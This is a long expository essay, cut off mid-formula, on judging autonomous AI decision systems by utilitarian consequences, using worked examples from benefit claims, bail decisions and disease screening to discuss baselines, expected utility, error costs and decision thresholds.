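# Judging autonomous AI systems by their consequences: utilitarian criteria for consequential decisions

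## What it means to judge an AI system by its consequences

Public agencies, hospitals, lenders and employers use AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about individual people. Utilitarianism, the moral theory whose classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, offers one way to evaluate such a system. A utilitarian compares how well off people are when the system decides with how well off they would be if someone or something else did.

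A utilitarian judges an AI system by how it affects people's lives. Suppose a system decides claims for housing benefit, and a tenant who has lost her job applies. If she gets her money in two days when a caseworker would have needed seven weeks, and she keeps her flat as a result, that counts in the system's favour. If she qualifies but the system refuses her and she is evicted, that counts against it. So does any harm to people who never filed a claim, such as the taxpayers who fund a payment made in error. Whether the system applies the regulations correctly and whether it costs less than the caseworkers did also matter, but only because of their effects on people.

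### Systems and decisions

An autonomous system makes decisions that take effect without a person deciding the individual case. A decision aid advises a person, who makes the final decision. The same software can be either. It is an autonomous system if a benefit office pays or refuses claims based on its output alone, and a decision aid if a caseworker reads the output and then makes up her own mind. Some cases fall in between, such as when a caseworker confirms four hundred decisions a day without opening a file.

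Two American states have drawn this line in law, in different places, and their rules take effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), California's rules apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The clicking caseworker fails that test, so her software is an autonomous system whatever the office calls it. Colorado's law also covers systems that only guide or assist a decision, provided the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

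Colorado regulates autonomous AI systems when they affect a "consequential decision". The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) lists the areas covered as education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. An ethical evaluation needs a somewhat wider definition, covering any decision that materially affects someone's health, liberty, income, safety or access to services. This includes decisions about bail as well as benefits.

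How much freedom a task leaves the system is separate from whether the system or a person makes the final decision. A narrow task has a fixed question and an agreed test of success, such as finding cancer on a scan. Reading the date of birth off a scanned passport in the benefit office is also a narrow task, because anyone with the passport can check the answer. Software that does this is fully autonomous if nobody looks at its output, but its task is still narrow. An independent decision is a choice that the system makes itself among actions whose effects, and often whose aims, nobody has fully specified in advance. For example, the benefit office might let the system choose whether to make an emergency payment, ask for more documents or open a fraud investigation. The regulations may permit all three, and the best choice depends on what happens to the claimant afterwards, and perhaps on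 how the office ranks quick relief against careful use of public money.

### The parts of utilitarianism

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell co-wrote, breaks utilitarianism into four claims. Consequentialism holds that the value of outcomes is what ultimately matters, so whether the benefit system broke a promise or followed a procedure matters only for its effects. Welfarism adds that the value of an outcome depends entirely on welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. Impartiality makes a given amount of welfare equally valuable whoever enjoys it, so the tenant's eviction counts just as much even if she is a foreigner or the officials dislike her. Aggregationism lets the evaluator add these amounts together, and a larger total is better.

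Utilitarians disagree about what welfare consists of. Some count only pleasure and the absence of pain, others the satisfaction of desires, and others a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. All of them can agree that the tenant is worse off without a home.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. For example, someone could judge the benefit system purely by its results but give extra weight to the results for the poorest claimants. That person is still a consequentialist but rejects the equal weighting of everyone's welfare.

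Philosophers and economists write the adding-up as a formula. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, gives the usual form:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Each u is the utility of one person, n is the number of people, and W is the value of the outcome as a whole. For a utilitarian, utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is in terms of welfare.

To evaluate a system, one needs this sum twice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the consequences of an action are the things that happen if you do it rather than the alternatives, which means that an AI system has no consequences to evaluate until the evaluator has named an alternative. That alternative is the baseline: whatever would have decided the case if the AI system had not. It might be a caseworker, an older computer program, or a queue in which the claim sits for months. The measure of the system is then the difference

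ΔW = W(system) − W(baseline)

where the baseline term stands for what would have happened to the same people under the other arrangement. Nobody observes that directly. An outcome of this kind, the one that would have followed a different decision, is a counterfactual outcome.

Suppose that a new system affects three claimants. Ana is 6 units better off than she would have been with a caseworker, because her money comes sooner. Ben is 2 units better off. Carl, whom the system wrongly refuses, is 5 units worse off. The total change is 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, and the system is an improvement. If Carl instead loses 9 units, the total is −1 and the system does harm, even though two people out of three still gain. The popular slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number is misleading for this reason: the sum tracks how much people gain and lose, and a majority of winners settles nothing.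 (Whether Ana's gain can make up for Carl's loss at all is a serious dispute, which belongs to the adding-up of gains and losses across people.)

Even if a system's total is positive, another available system may be better. In the traditional, maximizing version of utilitarianism, only the option that produces the most welfare is right. *Types of Utilitarianism* reports that leading utilitarians now more often favour a scalar version, in which the reason to choose an option grows stronger with the welfare it produces, and there is no sharp line between right and wrong. The scalar version suits evaluating AI systems fairly well, because an agency usually compares a few imperfect options and wants to know how much better one is than another.

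### Two meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" can cause confusion because AI engineers mostly use it for something other than welfare. Bentham, whom Broome quotes in *Utility* (1991), used it for the property in an object that tends to produce benefit or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. Economists later used it for a person's own good, and then for a number that represents her preferences. In this last sense, one thing has more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. This definition doesn't imply that what she prefers is good for her. Broome thinks the ambiguity has done so much damage that philosophers should stop using "utility" for a person's good.

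AI engineering inherited the preference sense of "utility." *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a dominant practice in which "reward" or "utility" stands for human preferences and the aim is to satisfy them as far as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice to the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one method that relies on it. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, infer a reward function from them, and train the model to score highly on that function.

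The inference needs some assumption about how choices relate to utility. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability P that a person makes choice c rises exponentially with the utility she can expect from it. The number β sets how reliably she chooses the option with the highest expected utility. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing that option. With β at 1, if raters pick answer A over answer B about 73% of the time, the model assigns A one more unit of utility than B. That difference is inferred from what raters pick, so it doesn't show whether A leaves anyone better off.

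The two senses can easily conflict in the benefit office. A claimant may prefer to withdraw a claim because she wrongly believes she does not qualify. A chat assistant that helps her withdraw it satisfies her preference but leaves her poorer.

The units differ as well. Economists often use a utility function that represents a person's preferences among risky prospects. The zero and unit of any such function are arbitrary, because if u represents her preferences, so does au + b, for any constant b and any positive a. If we multiply Carl's numbers by ten, they describe his preferences equally well, but his loss of 5 becomes a loss of 50, which far outweighs what Ana and Ben gain. We therefore cannot calculate W from preference data alone. We need a measure of welfare with the same unit for everyone.

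### A standard for judging and a method for deciding

Utilitarianism does not require an AI system to calculate utilities. Utilitarians distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes a decision right or wrong, from a decision procedure, which is the method someone uses to decide. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgment, and Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the standard need not be the end people consciously aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund rather than pick stocks.

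The benefit system might therefore only check five conditions and pay whenever all five hold, without calculating anybody's welfare. An evaluator can still compare how claimants fare under it with how they would have fared under the baseline, and may conclude that it does very well. Another system could estimate the welfare effect of each payment and choose the action with the highest estimate. If its estimates are poor, it will do worse by the standard it tries to apply, and a utilitarian will prefer the system that checks five conditions. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should generally prescribe a procedure dominated by rules.

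Much of the computer science literature on ethics concerns the procedure a machine uses to make decisions. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and examined how researchers had built those principles into machines' reasoning. They found that utilitarianism was discussed much more than some of its rivals, and concluded that designers need a definition of welfare before they can apply such principles. An evaluator who uses utility only as a standard for judging the machine needs that definition just as much, though the machine does not.

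### One decision, a rule, or a whole deployment

Utilitarians can evaluate more than single acts. *Types of Utilitarianism* uses the name "global utilitarianism" for the view that the same standard applies to anything of interest, including rules, policies and institutions. For an AI system, the three objects that matter most are a single decision, the decision rule behind it, and the deployment as a whole. A decision rule maps what is known about a case to an action.

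Suppose the benefit system refuses every claim without proof of address. A man who sleeps in his car applies and gets nothing. The refusal by itself is a bad decision, because paying him would have done more good. The rule could still be the best one available if the agency has no other way to stop many fraudulent claims. The deployment might be bad even if the rule is good. Perhaps the agency closed its telephone line when it bought the software, and people who cannot use the website have stopped applying, so a review of the system's decisions would miss their losses.

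Utilitarians disagree about whether the refusal is right. An act utilitarian judges it by its own consequences and calls it wrong. A rule utilitarian calls it right if it follows from the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. An agency can leave this dispute open for most purposes because it chooses a rule and a deployment rather than individual decisions. It chooses the rule when it configures the software, and the deployment when it decides on staffing, appeals and what happens to the old process.

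### Expected and actual results

Evaluators also have to choose between the results that a decision could reasonably be expected to have and the results that it had. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added together:

EU(action) = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₖUₖ

Each U is the value of one possible outcome as a whole, and k is the number of possible outcomes. A utilitarian who puts welfare into this formula treats one unit of welfare for certain as equal in value to an even chance of two units or none. Broome points out that this is a substantive and, on the face of it, implausible assumption, though he allows that it has a theoretical defence.

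A hypothetical claimant, David, is about to miss his rent. His documents suggest a 95% chance that he qualifies. The system can pay him at once or hold the claim for a month while someone checks. Paying at once is worth 10 units if he qualifies. If he does not, the office will demand the money back and leave him in debt, which counts as a loss of 40 units. Holding the claim is worth 4 units if he qualifies, because the money comes late, and nothing if he does not.

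- Pay at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5
- Hold the claim: 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 3.8

The system pays the claim, but David turns out not to qualify and ends up in debt. The decision was bad judged by its actual result, which was 40 units worse than holding the claim, but sound judged by its expected result. The office should want the system to make the same choice the next time it has the same evidence.

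A reckless decision can also turn out well. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a procedure that has a 1% chance of curing the patient and otherwise kills her. The patient is cured, so she is better off than she would have been, but the doctor was still reckless. The paper treats these verdicts as compatible because the actual result determines which choice a fully informed observer would have wanted, while whether a choice was rational on the evidence depends on its expected result.

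The judgment then depends heavily on whose probabilities go into the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the consequences someone foresaw from those he could have foreseen with more care. Its example is a father who fails to notice that the hamburger he serves his children is rotten. Similarly, if an evaluator relies on an AI system's own estimates, a badly built system's decisions can count as sound because it assigns high probabilities to unlikely outcomes. To catch such a system, an evaluator has to use the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

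Actual results are a good way to estimate those probabilities. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* points out that a bad result does not discredit a decision based on roughly accurate probabilities, but may be a sign that the probabilities were wrong. David's case alone can't show whether the 95% was accurate. If the system gave a thousand claimants the same 95% chance of qualifying, about fifty should turn out not to qualify. If three hundred turn out not to qualify, the true chance was nearer 70%. Paying at once was then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, while holding the claims was worth 2.8, so the system had been choosing the worse option every time.

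## The argument from accuracy and efficiency

The usual argument for letting an AI system decide is that people do the job badly and at great expense. It runs as follows:

1. People who make consequential decisions often err, and they disagree with each other about the same case.
2. An AI system errs less often, or costs less.
3. Errors and costs make people worse off.
4. So the AI system should decide.

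Because premise 2 contains an "or", a system can satisfy it by being cheap, even if it makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. The argument also assumes that if the system doesn't decide, an ordinary person working alone will. Both points create problems for the argument later, however good the evidence for the first two premises is.

### People against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes two ways to make a prediction from the same facts about a person, such as interview ratings, life history and test results. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the facts over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and makes a prediction. In the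 mechanical method, an equation produces the prediction. Researchers then check which method was right more often. In the book's conclusion, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strict the standard for including studies was. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

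By 2000, 136 studies had compared formulas with clinicians at predicting human health and behaviour. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined them in a meta-analysis. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

In about half of the studies, then, neither method was clearly more accurate. This still supports the argument, because a formula is cheaper than an equally accurate psychologist. But the evidence is narrower than the argument requires. Researchers could score only predictions whose outcomes could be checked later. In many of these studies, people had also supplied the inputs, such as the interviewer's ratings, so an office that gets rid of its interviewers as well as its decision-makers cannot rely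 on this comparison.

### Disagreement between judges

The second half of premise 1 is about inconsistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a survey in which researchers asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the same 16 hypothetical offenders. All the judges agreed to impose a prison term in only 3 of the 16 cases. In one case the average term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

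Real courts show similar variation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, points to asylum and immigration courts that assign cases to judges at random. With random assignment, judges should grant similar shares of claims, but the shares differ enormously. Some sequences of decisions also suggest that judges are more likely to refuse a claim just because they granted the last one.

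Statisticians separate this scatter, which Kahneman and his co-authors call noise, from bias, which is the average error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose two officers each calculate housing benefit for half of the claims. One overpays every tenant by $100 a month and the other underpays every tenant by $100. Together, their bias is zero, their noise is 100 and their mean squared error is 10,000. A program that underpays every tenant by $60 has zero noise, a bias of 60 and a mean squared error of 3,600. The program is more accurate by this measure, even though its bias is larger.

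Some disagreement between judges isn't error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a strict judge and a lenient judge may agree about how dangerous a defendant is. The strict judge would rather jail someone harmless than release someone who commits a crime, and the lenient judge has the opposite preference. If all variation between judges were like this, it would reflect their values, and more accurate predictions would not remove it.

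### The bail study

Police in the United States make about 10 million arrests a year. Within 48 hours of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, explain why this decision suits an algorithm: there are many cases, the courts hold a lot of information about each one, and the law requires the judge to base the decision on a prediction. In New York State, the judge predicts only whether the defendant will fail to appear in court.

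Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program to make that prediction from New York City's records. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. Comparing the program with the judges was hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released (the problem of selective labels). To address this, the researchers relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others.

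Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Cases are assigned at random, so the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers have records of how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. They can remove the 10 with the highest risk predicted by the program, as if it had jailed them, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. They can then compare how many court dates each group of 80 missed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers ran simulations under several assumptions about what those judges might have seen that was not in the records.

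According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the program could have cut crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could have done this while reducing racial disparities.

The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave the current charge too much weight, so they released high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and jailed low-risk ones who faced a serious charge.

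The study also gives evidence that judges differ in more than how they weigh crime against liberty. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from every level of risk, whereas judges who simply tolerated less risk would have jailed the next riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second program to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. The program reproduced the judges' general habits but not their variation from case to case, which suggests that much of that variation was noise.

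All of this is a simulation on past cases. The program did not release or jail anybody.

### What later research changed

Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a program take over the decisions in which judges make such mistakes was an improvement, but whether it was better to let it take over every decision depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct. These results support premise 1 but only part of the conclusion.

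The best objection to replacing everyone is that people sometimes have information that the program lacks. Meehl's example was a man whose habits predict that he will go to the cinema tonight but who has just broken his leg. Judges hear arguments in court, and doctors see patients in person. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could override a program's recommendations and found that the extra information can help, but that some judges use it badly. The judges who did better than the program were less likely to release people whose case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

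The tools that courts use are also mostly weaker than the program in the bail study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most of them add up points for a few factors, such as age and criminal record, and that machine learning is rare. A common measure of these tools is the chance that they give a higher score to a random person who later misbehaves than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in a review by Desmarais and colleagues. One of the six, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than judges in a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025). It misclassified more defendants and raised more false alarms, and following it would have led to more cash bail.

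Whether algorithms predict better than people also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 variables, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind claims of this kind and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. In that experiment, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, the algorithms did much better than people. They also did better in three other datasets, and when both people and algorithms had more information about each defendant. A judge rarely finds out the same day whether a defendant will turn up for trial, so the conditions without feedback are more realistic.

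Researchers therefore have good evidence that human decision-makers err and vary, but they have to establish premise 2 again for every new system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

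Better predictions don't always make people better off either. Liu and colleagues cite Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which identifies pupils who are likely to drop out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. Schools also need effective ways to help the pupils they identify.

### The return on public money

Ludwig and colleagues ask what governments get for their money when they buy such systems. Their measure is the marginal value of public funds:

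MVPF = B / (E − S)

B is what the people affected would pay for the change, E is the government's spending on it, and S is what the government later saves. If S is larger than E, the policy pays for itself, and by convention its MVPF is infinite.

Their main case is a new version of New York City's pretrial tool, which advises judges. The tool recommends many more people for release than its predecessor did. The authors assume that judges will follow it only in part, so that the city will jail about 1,000 fewer people a year. They value each avoided stay in jail at $3,200 to the defendant, for freedom and later earnings, which makes $3.2 million in total. An average stay lasts 115 days and costs the city about $1,500 a day, but most of that is fixed cost such as staff. Counting only a fifth of it, the city saves $34,500 a stay, or $34.5 million a year. News reports put the cost of the tool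 at $2.7 million. The authors raise this to $4 million and assume, cautiously, that the city has to rebuild the tool every year:

MVPF = (P + 3.2 million) / (4 million − 34.5 million) = infinity

P is what the rest of the public would pay, which the authors could not measure but take to be at least zero.

The "infinity" comes from the formula, as they acknowledge. Subtracting costs from benefits instead gives 3.2 + 34.5 − 4 = $33.7 million a year, plus P. At $34,500 a stay, the tool covers its cost once it prevents 116 jail stays. New York can expect to easily pass that number, but a small town that paid for its own tool might never reach it.

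More than nine tenths of the measured benefit goes to the city's budget, partly because the calculation puts a low price on freedom. Of the $3,200, about $2,200 is for liberty itself, or $19 a day, while the city saves $300 a day. The $19 is based on an estimate of what defendants would pay to avoid jail, and people awaiting trial in jail tend to have very little money. An evaluator who measured welfare would probably put the figure much higher, which would strengthen the argument for the tool in this case.

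Ludwig and colleagues find an infinite MVPF in three more cases:

- Choosing which workplaces to inspect by predicted injuries could prevent about 16,000 serious injuries. This would be worth $844 million to workers and $209 million in extra tax.
- Choosing which emergency patients to test for a heart attack by predicted risk, and setting a stricter threshold for testing, could save Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, about $4.8 billion a year.
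- An algorithm that placed college students in courses saved each student $150. It cost $140 per student to run and saved the government $230.

The college estimate comes from a randomised trial, while the first two estimates are projections of what would happen if inspectors or doctors followed the predictions. The authors also chose cases in which someone had built the algorithm carefully, and 19 of the 130 ordinary policies in a public library of MVPF estimates have infinite MVPFs too. On this evidence, they seem right to conclude that governments should spend more on developing and testing such systems, and to stop short of recommending wide adoption.

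### When savings outweigh worse decisions

In New York, most of the savings come from better decisions about whom to jail. A system can also save money simply by replacing staff. Suppose a caseworker in the benefit office errs in 8% of cases and an autonomous system in 6%. An error costs 1,000, whoever makes it. Handling a case costs 50 with the caseworker and 2 with the system. The expected cost of a case is the error rate times the cost of an error, plus the handling cost:

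- Caseworker: 0.08 × 1,000 + 50 = 130
- System: 0.06 × 1,000 + 2 = 62

The system saves 68 a case. Only 20 of this comes from better decisions, and the other 48 is saved labour. Because the labour saving is so large, the system could get much worse and still win. Its cost stays below the caseworker's as long as

error rate < 0.08 + 48 / 1,000 = 12.8%

Suppose the system errs in 12% of cases, compared with 8% for the caseworker. Its total cost is then 122 a case, still 8 less than the caseworker's. Over 10,000 claims, it makes 1,200 errors instead of 800. The 400 additional errors cost 400,000, but the office saves 480,000 in labour, so by this argument it should use the system.

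If an error costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit on the error rate falls from 12.8% to 8.48%. Savings on processing can therefore outweigh many mistakes about small sums but very few about homes or liberty, provided that the evaluator puts a realistic cost on the mistakes. The calculation also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. If that is 680,000, a system that saves 68 a case has to decide 10,000 claims to recover it, and one that saves 8 a case has to decide 85,000.

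If the errors are wrongful refusals, the office keeps the 480,000 and the refused applicants lose the 400,000. An office that bears none of the cost of errors saves 48 a case however bad its decisions are. Even if appeals and complaints make it bear a tenth of the cost, it still saves money at any error rate below 56%. Its accounts would therefore show a saving at error rates well above the point where the people it serves become worse off overall.

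*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes the same pattern in call centres. Companies cut labour costs by introducing phone menus and voice recognition, while customers lost time and grew frustrated. This may have maximised profit, but it was clearly not a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

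A defender of the argument can reply that saving money also adds to welfare, because the office could spend the 480,000 on faster appeals or higher benefits, and applicants as a group might then gain. That reply is fair if the office does spend the money this way, but the four premises do not guarantee that it will. The labour saving also consists partly of wages that caseworkers lose, so it counts in full only if they find other work that is about as good for them.

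### Compared with what?

The comparison so far has been between the system and an average caseworker. The office has other options, and the table gives invented but plausible figures for five of them. An error costs 1,000 under every option, and the system costs 62 a case.

| Baseline | Error rate | Handling cost | Total cost per case | Gain from the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average caseworker | 8% | 50 | 130 | +68 |
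| Simple written rule | 7% | 1 | 71 | +9 |
| Best expert | 1% | 50 | 60 | −2 |
| Caseworker with a decision aid | 3% | 22 | 52 | −10 |
| No screening: pay every claim | 5% | 0 | 50 | −12 |

The same system is a large improvement on the first line and a mistake on the last three.

A good system often looks ordinary when compared with a simple rule. In one study that Ludwig and colleagues cite, an algorithm that predicts police misconduct did only modestly better than counting each officer's earlier misconduct. Many agencies would also use such rules in practice. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. In housing, this is often a list of priority categories that reflect a loose mix of aims, such as medical need and ties to the area. An evaluator has to decide what the list was meant to achieve before calculating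 its error rate.

Comparing a system with the best expert is usually unfair, since one excellent caseworker can't decide every claim. Angelova and colleagues' results still make the comparison relevant, because an office that can identify which staff outperform the system can leave those workers' cases to them and automate the rest.

The decision aid is harder to dismiss, because an office that can buy the system can nearly always use the same software to advise its staff. Defenders of full automation reply that people make poor use of good advice. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants who saw an algorithm's predictions became more accurate but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The figures in the table hold only if caseworkers use the aid well and save time by it. If they ignore it, their error rate returns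 to 8% and the system is clearly better, so the office has to find out how its own staff would use the advice.

"No screening" does well in the table because only 5% of the applicants don't qualify, so paying everyone is right 95% of the time, more often than the system is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about crime. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that anyone needs a system to decide. But if word gets round that everyone is paid, more people who don't qualify may apply. If their share reaches 7%, paying everyone costs 70 a case and the system is better again.

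The money may also be better spent on something other than sorting applicants. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the welfare gained from better predictions with the welfare gained from expanding access, and derives conditions under which each is worth more. If a city has 100 housing vouchers and 1,000 families in need, a better ranking changes which 100 families get one. Spending the money on more vouchers would help families that even a perfect ranking leaves out.

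The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out what a system has done for people, she has to compare it with the arrangement it replaced, even if that was a bad caseworker or a crude list. To advise the office on what to do next, she has to compare every option it could realistically adopt. If a vendor reports only that its system beats the average caseworker, it has made the first comparison at best, and an office deciding whether to buy the system still needs to know how it compares with the other options.

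## How errors and benefits are given weights

The comparison of the benefit office's five options gave every error the same weight, 1,000. But the office can either refuse a tenant who qualifies, who may then lose her flat, or pay someone who doesn't qualify, which costs the public money. A utilitarian has no reason to expect these errors to be equally bad. To evaluate a system, she needs to know how many errors of each kind it makes and how much each kind hurts people.

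### Why accuracy is not utility

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that screens people for a disease. The system can flag a healthy person (a false positive) or miss a sick one (a false negative). Two rates measure how often it avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly.

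In a group of 1,000 people, 100 have a disease. System A has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, so it misses 40 sick people and raises 18 false alarms. It is right about the other 942, an accuracy of 94.2%. System B has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it misses 10 sick people and raises 90 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 90.0%, so a hospital that chooses by accuracy will buy A.

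To compare the systems by their effects on patients, the hospital has to put a price on each error. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and π the share of people who have the disease. The expected loss per person is then

L = π × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × F

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, M is 10 and F is 1. System A's loss is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.418 per person, or 418 per 1,000 people, and System B's is 190 per 1,000. Per 1,000 people, B raises 72 more false alarms than A but misses 30 fewer sick people, so B is better whenever a miss is more than 72 / 30 = 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

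The hospital could also flag nobody, or flag everybody. Each of the four options is best at some price:

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss if a miss costs 10 false alarms | Best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 | under 0.3 false alarms |
| System A | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 418 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| System B | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 190 | 2.4 to 81 |
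| Flag everybody | 0 | 900 | 10.0% | 900 | over 81 |

Flagging nobody is exactly as accurate as system B, although it finds none of the sick.

Researchers who report accuracy are making a value judgment, even if they hope to leave such judgments to someone else. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that ranking systems by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected loss with M equal to F. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure, reported in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers.

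Their example of what weighting both errors equally implies is prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Suppose death counts as a loss of 1 and erectile dysfunction as a loss of 0.5. A healthy man who has the treatment loses 0.5. A man whose cancer the doctors miss loses 1, but treatment would also have meant a loss of 0.5, so the miss leaves him only 0.5 worse off. The two errors are then equally bad. Anyone who evaluates this screening by accuracy is therefore acting as if erectile dysfunction were half as bad as death.

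### The threshold for acting

Most systems give a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts on it. Lowering this threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms. Systems A and B could be the same program with two different thresholds.

The best threshold follows from the two costs. Suppose a person has the disease with probability p. Acting is a mistake if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing is a mistake if she is sick, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

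p > F / (F + M)

The probability threshold is the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If a false negative is ten times as harmful as a false positive, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is 50%.

The same rule covers David, the claimant about to miss his rent. If he qualifies, paying him at once is worth 6 units more than holding the claim (10 instead of 4), but if he doesn't, it is worth 40 units less. The office should pay at once if the chance that he qualifies is above 40 / (40 + 6), or about 87%. His documents suggested a 95% chance, which was high enough, but a true chance of 70% would not have been.

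The threshold only helps if the probabilities are about right, and some popular measures don't show whether they are. The ranking measure that researchers used for the pretrial tools depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would leave this measure unchanged, even though doctors would then advise women who almost certainly have cancer against the surgery they need.

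Accuracy can fall when a model's probabilities improve. Van Calster and his colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women due for surgery. Doctors often recommend advanced (more extensive) surgery when that probability is 10% or more. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, so it was 79% accurate. The researchers then adjusted its probabilities to match more closely how often tumours were malignant. Sensitivity rose, but accuracy fell markedly. Accuracy favours the decisions that a 50% threshold would produce, whereas doctors who use a 10% threshold deliberately accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

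### Net benefit

Hardly any doctor can say what a missed cancer costs in units of welfare. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed to start from something easier to answer, which is how likely a disease has to be before a patient would choose treatment. This threshold t reveals the ratio of the two costs, because the formula above implies that F / M = t / (1 − t). A patient who wants treatment at any risk above 10% is treating a miss as 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio goes into a measure called net benefit:

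NB = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

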